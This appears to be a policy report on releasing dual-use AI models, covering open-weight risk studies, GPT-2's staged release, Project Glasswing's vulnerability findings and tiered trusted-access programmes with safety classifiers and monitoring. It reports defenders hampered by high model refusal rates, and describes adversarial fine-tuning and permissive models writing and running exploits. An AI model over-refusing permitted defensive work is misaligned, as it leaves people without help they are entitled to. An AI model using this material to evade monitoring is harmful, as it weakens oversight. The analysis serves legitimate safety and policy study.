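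The study probably overstates the added risk from gpt-oss in some ways and understates it in others. It did not give the rival models the same malicious training, so it underestimated what attackers could already do with them and made gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was. It also used fairly simple tools and a limited set of training material, and a real attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. Some results were uncertain by several percentage points, about the same size as the differences the study was meant to measure.

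They also admit that they considered only test scores, although models may differ in how easy they are to run and modify. A model that is no more capable than its rivals may still lead to more misuse if many more people can run it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip, and the smaller one can run on machines with 16 gigabytes of memory.

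Before publication, OpenAI asked SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the urgent ones, and added training data and a new test as a result. It declined to use a stronger method of getting good answers from the models in every test, because it expected little further gain. It also kept a laboratory test that a reviewer considered a poor guide to real danger, because it thought dropping the test would leave a gap.

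The remaining urgent recommendation bears most directly on marginal risk. A criminal can use the stronger closed model for most of a project and turn to an open one whenever the closed model refuses. Reviewers wanted OpenAI to estimate how well open models could fill those gaps. OpenAI replied that its closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks, so the comparison would reveal little about real malicious ones. That is a fair point about those tests, but it leaves the reviewers' question unanswered. An open model that is weaker than o3 at everything could still add to the danger if it helps with a step that o3 refuses.

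The baseline also changed during the study. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. After Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, OpenAI ran follow-up tests and found them competitive with the retrained model. The same weights would have looked more like an advance in biological capability a few weeks earlier. Wallace and colleagues seem aware of the problem, since they recommend considering absolute risk as well, in case a series of open releases reaches a dangerous level in small steps.

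The study only partly supports premise 2. It estimates the model's capability, but not how many people would misuse gpt-oss, how much damage they would do, or how much harm defenders would prevent with it. It finds that the release would add little risk, but premise 2 requires that the release cause less harm than the alternatives. OpenAI's model card describes benefits, notably health information in places where cost and privacy limit the use of hosted models. These benefits could justify a small added risk, but that argument requires weighing benefits against harms, which harm reduction is supposed to make unnecessary.

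### From "already available" to "acceptable to release"

When a model's marginal risk is low, it is easy to infer that there is nothing wrong with releasing it, because people can already get the capability elsewhere. This inference is sometimes sound. If a file is on thousands of servers and nobody can remove it, one more copy makes almost no difference.

But a capability can exist and still be out of reach for most of the people who would misuse it. Photoshop could produce fake sexual images decades ago, yet Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models added considerable risk because they removed the need for skill. In biology, they cited two studies in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to dangerous information compared with the internet alone, and they doubted that information was the main obstacle to an attack. Their inference seemed reasonable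 for the models of that time, but by July 2025 OpenAI was treating its ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology, so a developer could no longer assume that a new model offered nothing beyond a web search.

A model that teaches the same microbiology as a university may be less acceptable because it can teach far more people. Suppose each person who learns a certain technique has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it to cause a catastrophe that cancels all the good done by everyone else who learned it. The chance of catastrophe is about 1 per cent if 100 people learn the technique, but over 99.99 per cent if 100,000 do. A society could sensibly train the 100 specialists and object to a tool that trains 100,000 people. The argument is weaker for fraud and other crimes that do not undo everyone else's benefits, because their harms and benefits grow at roughly the same rate as more people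 learn.

It also matters whether the existing source can be shut down. If a capability is available only through hosted models, publishing the weights of a similar model makes a reversible danger permanent, even if the models score the same.

One reply is that the existing danger may itself need fixing. The inference treats what is already available as if someone had decided that it was acceptable. People have more or less decided that about microbiology courses, but nobody decided it about a leaked model, or about one that a company published before anyone understood what it could do. *marginal risk is bs*, a forum post, objects that reasoning from marginal risk makes unacceptable dangers seem normal, when developers ought to be agreeing not to build such systems at all. Its criticism is of the general policy, not of a single developer deciding in a world where the danger already exists.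 The post also notes that there are only about three to ten leading developers. If they contribute equally to the total risk, each is responsible for a tenth to a third of it, which is not negligible when the total is very large.

The strength of the reply depends on whether a fix is possible. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was generally not feasible to stop the spread of image models that already ran on phones and laptops. But they thought it was feasible and warranted to act against the distribution of versions tailored to sexual images of real people. The developer of another general image model could therefore argue, with some justification, that withholding it would change little. Someone who published another tailored version could not argue this, because each new copy undermines an effort that might work. The claim that a less careful developer will soon release the same capability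 is a separate one, because it concerns a future release.

### The case for open weights

The strongest case for publishing weights is that open models protect people in ways that hosted models cannot, and that it is dangerous in itself for a few companies to control the most capable systems. This case does not require that the risks existed before the release.

Defence is the part of the case for release most relevant to premise 2. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that defenders can inspect an open-weight model, adapt it to their own systems and run it on their own machines to look for flaws or respond to an attack. A hospital that must not send confidential data to an outside company can still use such a model, and so can an organisation without a reliable internet connection. Defenders also don't need a provider's continued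 permission. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, its customers lost access, whereas they could have kept using weights they had downloaded.

Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims. Some research on how models work requires direct access to the parameters, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies often retire closed models, which makes it impossible to repeat earlier experiments. Safety filters can also obstruct legitimate research, such as simulating toxic behaviour to study it. Anyone with enough money and expertise can retrain gpt-oss, for example, and see whether OpenAI's study underestimated it, whereas outsiders usually have to take claims about a closed model's worst-case abilities largely on trust.

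A broader argument for release concerns power. The developer of a closed model decides alone what counts as acceptable behaviour for a system that millions of people may use for information or work. With open weights, people in other countries and professions can make different decisions and adapt models to languages that a large company might neglect. Having a variety of models can also limit accidents. Kapoor and colleagues compare reliance on a single model with the widespread use of the same types of processor, which allowed the Meltdown and Spectre flaws to create enormous security problems.

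An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute gives this case some indirect support. It argues that harm arises from the interaction of technology, institutions and people, so making one component safer may not reduce the harm. After Hurricane Katrina, the authorities spent 14.5 billion dollars on flood defences for New Orleans, although weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. If the damage from AI misuse also depends on the state of hospitals' computers and the capacity of the police, restricting a model may achieve less than its developer expects, and equipping outside defenders may achieve more. The essay does not conclude that developers should publish weights.

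Each of these benefits has limits that advocates of openness often concede. Researchers who have a model's weights but not its training data cannot trace where its biases came from. Open models do little to reduce concentration in the market for specialised chips. Tse and colleagues work for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that has released open models, so they are unlikely to be hostile to openness. They still recommend more cautious risk thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw the weights after release.

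A developer who measures the risks of release against today's models should measure the benefits against them too, not against a world without open models. If a comparable open model already exists, defenders can already run it and researchers can already examine it, which makes much of the added benefit small along with the added risk. Competition is a partial exception, because another independent supplier makes it harder for any one company or government to cut users off, even if its model is no better than the ones they already have.

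## Staged release: learning from delay and giving defenders time

By delaying the general release of a dual-use model, a developer may learn how people misuse it while there is still time to change plans, and may give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get the same capability. These aims can conflict, because a developer learns most about misuse by letting in ordinary users, some of whom will misuse the model, while giving defenders a head start requires keeping almost everyone else out. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 in 2019 mainly to learn, and Anthropic started Project Glasswing in 2026 mainly to help defenders.

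### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 continued whatever text a user gave it, in paragraphs that were unusually coherent for the time. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company published four versions, from the smallest to the largest by number of parameters.

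| Date | Version | Other material from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million parameters | A paper on the model |
| May 2019 | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions and a simple detector |
| August 2019 | 774 million | A first report on social impacts |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

Between releases, OpenAI's staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They also spoke to policymakers in defence and intelligence and built small demonstrations of possible misuse. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no direct misuse on public forums and no sign that anyone was writing the necessary code. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the discussion to press coverage of the launch, and noticed that the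 people involved understood little about machine learning. If they are right, much of the discussion OpenAI found was a reaction to its own warnings.

One research partner, a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, studied how GPT-2 could be misused by training it further on four collections of extremist writing. The resulting models' output mostly matched the ideology of their sources, and GROVER, an existing detector for machine-written news, recognised much less of it. Misuse was therefore feasible for someone with moderate skill, even though there was hardly any sign of it on the forums.

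Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested how credible people found the model's news stories. They gave the model the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had it write the rest. For each version of the model, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the two largest versions was not statistically significant, and Kreps and McCain concluded that the largest was not significantly more open to misuse than the 774-million version. This is weak reassurance, because they expected the difference to become significant with more respondents. The largest version's best stories also scored higher than the 774-million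 version's best, and someone spreading propaganda can generate many stories and use only the best.

OpenAI also worked on detecting the model's text. In a test where guessing would be right half the time, its simple detector correctly classified passages as generated or human 88 per cent of the time for the smallest version of the model, but only 74 per cent for the largest. The stronger detector, which OpenAI released in November, reached about 95 per cent on the largest version. But if 1 post in 100 on a website is machine-written and the detector correctly classifies about 95 per cent of posts of either kind, about five out of six posts it flags will be by humans. An opponent can also make detection harder by training the model further. In another test, OpenAI used the original GPT-2 to detect text from a copy that it had trained further on Amazon reviews, and accuracy dropped to 76 per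 cent.

Other people began replicating the model before OpenAI had finished releasing it. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his own replication but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy would no longer work, since motivated people could reproduce the largest version from public information. They had also been largely unable to find out how far other replication efforts had got, so OpenAI was choosing the length of its delay without knowing how soon someone else might release a comparable model.

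One objection to staged release was that withholding a model also holds back defence. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced the text generator GROVER, found that GROVER detected its own outputs with 92 per cent accuracy, and argued that releasing large generators would therefore help people defend against them. OpenAI agreed that release had such benefits but replied that it also enables misuse, and that no detector is foolproof. OpenAI's own best detector was built on a model that does not generate text, which weakens the claim that defenders need the generator.

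The nine months produced detectors, experiments and a template contract for sharing models with researchers, but they did not show that GPT-2 was safe to release. OpenAI found "minimal evidence of misuse", which is consistent with a harmless model, but also with capable misusers who were working in private or needed more time.

### From larger models to wider groups

The meaning of "staged release" has changed since then. For GPT-2, each stage was a larger model that anyone could download. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It recommends using such periods for independent audits, with a neutral "staged release board" deciding who gets early access. Auditors who depend on the developer for access may otherwise fear losing it if they publish unflattering results.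 OpenAI's contracts with its GPT-2 partners are a mild example of this problem. Partners had to submit manuscripts to OpenAI 30 days before sending them to a publisher and get its written approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds.

By 2023, Solaiman used "staged release" to mean any gradual release over a predetermined period, with the time between stages reserved for monitoring malicious users and studying harms. She warned that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. In 2026, the stages usually differ by who has access. Defenders get a model first, and the public gets it later, often with more safeguards.

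This change affects what a developer can learn. OpenAI released larger and larger versions of GPT-2 to the same users, so it had to infer how a larger model would behave from a smaller one. This was unreliable even for detection, because detectors trained on the smaller versions did worse on text from the larger ones. A developer that releases a single model to one group of users after another knows what the model can do, but has to guess what each new group will do with it. The good conduct of vetted security teams at large companies is very little evidence of how criminals will behave.

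### When waiting teaches something

A delay helps a developer learn about misuse only if the developer would be able to see the misuse, the misuse would appear before the delay ends, and it could change what the developer does next.

GPT-2 only partly met the condition of visibility. OpenAI could read public forums, where it expected to find amateurs and moderately skilled programmers, but Solaiman and colleagues admit that state-sponsored groups are very hard to observe. A developer can see much more through a hosted service, but it could find no misuse in a large sample and still have many cases overall. Suppose it examines 10,000 uses of a model and finds no serious misuse. If the true rate of serious misuse is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which drops below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds about 3 in 10,000. The developer can be fairly confident that the rate is below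 3 in 10,000, but that still allows up to 300 serious misuses in a million uses. If its reviewers recognise only one misuse in ten, the limit rises to 3,000.

The misuse must also appear early. People need time to learn about a model, build tools around it and find a way to profit from it. Solaiman and colleagues thought the main obstacle to large-scale misuse of GPT-2 was the human supervision it needed to produce consistently convincing messages. They expected somebody to eventually build an interface that let unskilled people use such a model, but could not say when. Nine months without evident misuse are weak evidence about a danger that depends on a tool nobody has built yet. Some severe harms may have no early cases at all, so waiting would give no warning of them.

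Finally, the developer must be willing to change the next step in response to the evidence. A developer that would release the larger model regardless of what it found has only postponed the risk. Ideally, it would decide beforehand which findings would lead it to stop, add safeguards or narrow access. OpenAI said that examples of real misuse would affect the timing of its releases. But Solaiman and colleagues found it difficult to weigh harms and benefits before publication, and called for principled frameworks for doing so. Because people could download GPT-2, the findings could affect only versions not yet released.

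### A head start for defenders

A developer can delay a model's general release to create a defensive window, a period when defenders have a capability and attackers do not. Defenders can then use the model to find and repair some software flaws before attackers can use it to find them. The case for this window does not depend on learning anything about misuse, since the developer may already be certain that attackers will use the model this way.

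Progress in repairing flaws can be misleading, because an attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw. Suppose a bank's software contains three unknown flaws, and each week the bank has a 5 per cent chance of repairing each flaw that remains. After 12 weeks, the chance that a particular flaw has been repaired is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46 per cent. If the repairs are independent, the chance that all three have been repaired is only about 10 per cent. That chance would reach 90 per cent after 66 weeks.

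The window can still help when some flaws remain, because the attacker has to find one. If the attacker has a 20 per cent chance of finding each remaining flaw, the probability of a break-in falls from 49 per cent without repairs to 29 per cent after 12 weeks. That is a large benefit, even though the bank is almost certainly still vulnerable. A developer could fairly say that the window had prevented many break-ins, but not that it had made the software safe.

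These numbers also hold only if the bank keeps working at the same pace, which depends on its incentives. A breach may harm customers more than it harms the bank, which would give the bank less reason to hurry than is best for society. Making the bank liable for the damage is an obvious remedy.

### Gans's model of timing and liability

*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models this situation as a contest between a bank and an attacker, who both search the bank's software for unknown vulnerabilities. The bank repairs each one it finds, but the attacker needs to find only one to cause a breach. A policymaker chooses how long the bank has the AI model to itself before an attack can begin. The policymaker also chooses how much of the harm from a breach the bank must pay for, which determines how hard the bank searches during that time. Gans's policy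 results apply when the bank's initial exposure is small enough, so they may not hold for software full of flaws.

Gans finds that making the bank liable for only part of the cost of a breach can be better than making it liable for the whole cost, even when there is a defensive window. Stronger liability makes the bank search and repair more. The attacker anticipates this and hurries to act before opportunities disappear. The bank's extra spending may then exceed the harm it prevents.

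An invented example shows how this can happen. A breach causes 100 units of harm, and the bank can spend either 10 or 18 units on defence. The attacker hurries only if it expects the bank to spend 18.

| Bank's spending | Chance of breach if the attacker takes its time | Chance of breach if the attacker hurries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 25% |
| 18 | 10% | 15% |

Under full liability, the bank bears its own spending plus all of the expected harm. Spending 18 instead of 10 lowers its cost from 30 units to 28 if the attacker takes its time, and from 35 to 33 if the attacker hurries. So the bank spends 18, the attacker hurries, and the total cost is 33. If the bank has to pay for only half of the harm, spending 10 always costs it less. The attacker then takes its time, and the total cost to the bank and its customers is 10 plus 20, or 30, so society is better off even though the bank spends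 less on defense.

The result depends on the attacker being able to respond by hurrying. While the developer keeps the attacker from using the model, the bank can work hard without starting a race. So in Gans's model, a longer window never lowers the best level of liability and usually raises it. If the window is long enough, full liability is best. But a long window also keeps the model from everyone else who would benefit from it, so a shorter window with only partial liability can be better.

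Depending on the circumstances, a developer may do best to withhold a model, stage access to it or release it immediately. A simplified calculation, which leaves out liability and the attacker's response, shows when each option is best. Suppose that delaying general release prevents 10 units of harm in the first week, and that each further week prevents 5 per cent less than the week before because fewer flaws remain. If each week of delay forgoes 4 units of benefit, the developer should wait 18 weeks, since the nineteenth would prevent slightly less than 4 units of harm. If each week forgoes 12 units, the developer should release the model immediately. If the harm remaining after all useful repairs would still exceed the benefits of general use, the developer should withhold the model.

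Gans also considers AI that gets better at finding flaws for both attackers and defenders. Staged access is then the better choice in more situations, but the window need not be longer, presumably because a bank with better tools also checks its software faster. If general availability becomes more valuable, that can justify both a shorter window and weaker liability.

The recommendation of partial liability deserves some caution. It depends on how strongly attackers respond to the prospect of repairs, which a court or regulator could hardly measure and banks would have an obvious interest in exaggerating. The more robust point is that a period of exclusive access works better when combined with an incentive to use it, because access does little for a company that leaves the findings unaddressed.

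In the model, the bank also owns its software and repairs every flaw it finds. Real banks depend on operating systems, browsers and free software libraries that other people maintain. Liability may make a bank press those people for repairs, but it does not give volunteer maintainers more time to make them.

### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing is the largest test of the defensive window so far. Anthropic had developed Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that turned out to be exceptionally good at finding software flaws and writing exploits. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) summarises the independent tests. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, the model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network in 3 of 10 attempts, though nobody was defending the network. It scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to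 write working exploits, while the strongest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored 38.1 and 40.7.

Anthropic announced the project on 7 April 2026 with 11 other launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so their head start began before the announcement.

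On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was admitting about 150 more organisations. A week later, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, it released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards around its most dangerous functions, including cybersecurity. The public version therefore came about nine weeks after the initial announcement, although the June government directive soon interrupted access to it. Defenders had longer before others could use the unrestricted capability, provided that the safeguards worked and nobody gained access to Mythos without permission.

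### What the partners found and what maintainers repaired

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in roughly the first month. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Outsiders cannot check most of these claims yet. By convention, people who find a flaw keep the details private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, to give users time to update.

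More detail is available for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and by 22 May had found 23,019 possible flaws. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity, and that number shrank at each later step.

| Open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical, May 2026 | Number |
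|---|---|
| Candidates | 6,202 |
| Candidates that people had assessed | 1,752 |
| Assessed candidates that were real flaws | 1,587 |
| Assessed candidates that were also high or critical | 1,094 |

About 90 per cent of the assessed candidates were real flaws, but only 62 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity to maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic sent some of these reports without human checking because the maintainers had asked for raw reports.

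Anthropic states that a serious flaw found by Mythos takes two weeks to patch on average. That average probably includes only flaws that already have a patch. If so, it is too low, because the hardest repairs were still unfinished. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. Anthropic concluded that the limit on security was now checking, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them.

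Later figures are worse. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger in early September and found 202 fixes out of 26,153 findings. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the company had 37,966 findings by November but only 217 fixes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* breaks down the 7,349 findings that had reached the ledger. Of these, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Of the remaining 5,276, the company had not yet reported 193, and had reported another 4,866 but not marked them as fixed.

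Maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of the flaws reported to them. This is a fairer measure of the project than comparing 217 fixes with nearly 38,000 findings, because most of those findings had never reached a maintainer. By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. The 4 per cent figure is probably still too low. The number of findings in the ledger more than doubled between September and November, so many maintainers had received their reports only recently. Anthropic had also warned in May that it could miss patches released without a public notice. At a rate of 15 fixes in two months, the remaining reports would take about 50 years to clear, which suggests that the ledger is a poor record of repairs. It also leaves out the partners' fixes to their own software.

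VulnCheck sells information about software vulnerabilities and is openly sceptical of Anthropic's claims, but the maintainers' complaints also cast doubt on those claims. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and examined 34. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor. One project may be unrepresentative, and Anthropic claimed that 94.2 per cent of its assessed findings were real. However, it had also begun sending unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them and offering a tool that leaves the checking to them. This speeds up reporting but shifts work to maintainers, who may have less time for it.

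Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* blames government policy as well as developers. It argues that finding vulnerabilities faster has not led to fixing them faster, and that the US government has focused on restricting models instead of helping critical infrastructure. The record supports this argument, at least for open-source software. More time would help these projects less than more people to check reports and write patches.

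### What changed at the companies with access

The companies that received Mythos did better with their own software. Mosk compared the 12 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms excluded throughout. He used the public record of disclosed vulnerabilities from October 2025 to September 2026 and applied difference-in-differences, as Packham did for needle exchange.

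Disclosures by firms with access rose by about 120 per cent relative to the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 more per firm each month. Disclosures of serious flaws rose even more. The typical time between reserving an identification number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that the firms were not clearing a backlog. Flaws that firms credited to their own staff rose from about 4 per firm each month to 32, as one would expect if the model was responsible.

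The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Mosk used 26 large non-Chinese firms for comparison instead, the increase was only about 40 per cent. This comparison ended in May, before some of these firms may have gained access, so it missed the months with the largest increase. But these firms may be a better guide to what the partners would have done without Mythos, because the Chinese firms were mostly much smaller and followed different disclosure rules.

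The extra discoveries did not visibly slow repairs. Mosk looked at flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, an independent programme that collects researchers' reports, had sent to software companies. Firms with access took no longer to fix these than before, and the data make a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent unlikely. Even before the project, however, they had fixed only 28 per cent of such flaws within 90 days. Linux distributions, which package software for users, continued to ship fixes for published flaws in a median of one day.

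These results are compatible with the poor open-source figures. A large company can assign its own engineers to fix its code, whereas reports to a volunteer project wait until somebody has time to read them. Anthropic gives the same explanation for the contrast with business customers, who used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. Mosk's measurements also cover only flaws that companies had disclosed. They disclosed roughly 470 more a month than he would have expected, while Anthropic reported over 10,000 serious findings in the first month. Many of those may not have been fixed yet.

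Some of the benefit may have spread beyond the partners. Outside researchers often earn money by reporting flaws to software companies, and the partners' own searches now competed with them. Mosk estimates that a researcher who had worked only on the partners' software reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in the software of other non-Chinese companies. Part of the decline may be the continuation of an earlier trend. Still, if researchers did move, the partners' access to Mythos led people to spend more time examining the software of companies without it.

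### Whether attackers lost opportunities

More disclosures are useful only if they leave attackers with less to exploit. Attackers had earlier exploited 1.4 per cent of the partners' disclosed flaws within a month, and Mosk found that this share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. He calls the result suggestive rather than established, because only 13 firms had access and few flaws were exploited.

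The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can also fall even if no attacks are prevented. Suppose companies disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14, or 1.4 per cent. If companies then disclose 2,400 flaws and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls to about 0.6 per cent. Mosk observed something close to this. The number of exploited flaws did not change detectably compared with large non-Chinese firms, although his data could not rule out a moderate rise or fall.

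Attackers can learn from each disclosure where to look, and public exploit code for the partners' flaws rose roughly in line with disclosures. Attackers could have used this information against people who had not installed the patches, but there is no evidence so far that they did. There is also no evidence yet that the window reduced attacks. Mosk points out that most of the exploits attackers used in those months probably predated the launch, so any benefit would take longer to appear. He also could not observe when users installed patches.

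### How long the window can last

A developer controls when it releases its own model, but not when attackers get a comparable one, such as an open-weight model. Mosk cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that two leading Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. If the same lag applied to Mythos, open-weight models would match it between early August and early November 2026. This extrapolation may not hold, because Mythos was an unusually large advance and GLM-5.2, released in June, scored 21.4 on ExploitBench, less than half of Mythos's score.

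| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| From the Glasswing announcement to a public version with safeguards | About 9 weeks |
| Average time to patch a serious flaw, according to Anthropic | 2 weeks |
| Usual further wait before publishing details of a patched flaw | About 45 days |
| Lag of leading open-weight models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |

If a maintainer received a report on the day of the launch, patched the flaw in two weeks and gave users 45 days to update, the process would take 59 days, just within the nine weeks. If the report arrived a month later, the process would end after the public release but possibly still before the open-weight models arrived. By early November, even the longest estimate of seven months had nearly passed, and the ledger still listed 4,866 reported flaws without a recorded fix. Even allowing for gaps in the ledger, the window was probably too short for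 most open-source projects.

The window may also have been shorter than the test scores suggest. The R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster Not New* describes an experiment by Aisle, a startup that sells vulnerability repair. Aisle gave cheap open-weight models code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. All eight models detected the main example, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and one of them cost only 11 cents per million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). But Aisle had already picked out the relevant code, and finding it among millions of lines is much of the difficulty. Recognising a flaw is also easier than writing a working exploit for it. Still, the experiment shows that attackers with weaker models could find some of the same flaws, especially once a patch or a public report told them which part of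 the program to examine.

Developers can justify restricting a model as protection only until open-weight models catch up. After that, attackers can download a comparable model, while the hospitals, small companies and volunteer maintainers who were not chosen as partners still lack access to the original and would face attackers with better tools than their own.

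## Restricted release: who gets access and who decides

A developer who restricts a release has to distinguish defenders from attackers, often when both want the same output. By August 2026, many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A trusted access programme gives verified users a model that refuses less often than the public version.

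### How a trusted access programme works

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now runs trusted access as part of Daybreak, its set of security products. Applicants first prove who they are. Willison (2026), an independent developer, wrote on his blog that individuals using the early version sent a photo of a government ID, which an outside company called Persona processed.

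Applicants also state a purpose. OpenAI may ask about an organisation's security expertise, the defensive work it plans and the account it will use. The company reviews each request before granting access, and customers of its other services are not guaranteed approval. Stating a purpose is useful even though a criminal can invent one, because it sets limits that the developer can enforce later. Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell their access or build it into a service for their own customers.

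Approved users then receive one of several tiers of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difference with a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. The same model with trusted access wrote the exploit and notes on fixing the flaw, but refused to try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version, built the attack and ran it successfully against a test service. A request to attack a website doesn't show whether the user owns it, so at the highest tier the developer depends heavily on what it knows about the user.

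A vetted user's account is worth stealing, so these programmes also require better account security. From September 2026 OpenAI required everyone with an individual Daybreak account to log in with a hardware key, a small physical device that prevents a thief from getting in by tricking someone into revealing a password. Organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber through its API must send their requests from approved network addresses. The reduced refusals are also off until an administrator turns them on for particular staff or projects.

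The developer then monitors what approved users do. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes automatic classifiers that check the model's output as it appears. If they find a likely violation, they can pause the output while a larger model reviews the conversation and decides whether to withhold the answer. Flagged activity can also lead to a review of the whole account. A month of requests to bypass logins at unrelated companies is much stronger evidence of misuse than a single request.

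Monitoring requires data that customers may not want to share. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms, and says it uses the data only for safety. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit access to permissive models for customers whose data it does not retain. An organisation with strict confidentiality duties could therefore be unable to join even if it passes every other check.

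If a user breaks the rules, the developer can withdraw access, though the user keeps any exploits already obtained.

### What each tier permits

By the end of November 2026, OpenAI offered three levels of access. Two of them were Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Daybreak Blue was for most defensive work, such as examining malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red was for more aggressive authorised work, including trying to break into a client's systems to find weaknesses.

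| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
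| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Blue is much closer to ordinary access than to Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models comply with advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5 per cent of them under ordinary safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue, while GPT-5.6 Cyber complied with 95.0 per cent with Red. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, complied with only 57.3 per cent, and security researchers had complained about its refusals. The test measured how often the models complied, not how skilled they were, and it deliberately used difficult requests, so Blue may make much more difference to everyday work. But admitting an attacker to Red is clearly a more serious mistake than admitting one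 to Blue.

Anthropic used a different design in June 2026, when it released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity safeguards, went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that would remove only the biology and chemistry safeguards. Matching permissions to a profession limits the damage from admitting the wrong person, since a dishonest biologist would get no extra help with hacking.

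Anthropic reported that these substitutions occurred in under 5 per cent of sessions, but they affected some users much more than others. At launch, Fable passed most biology and chemistry requests to the older model, so a biologist outside the programme lost much of the benefit of the new one. Someone who used Fable to plan holidays would hardly have noticed the safeguards.

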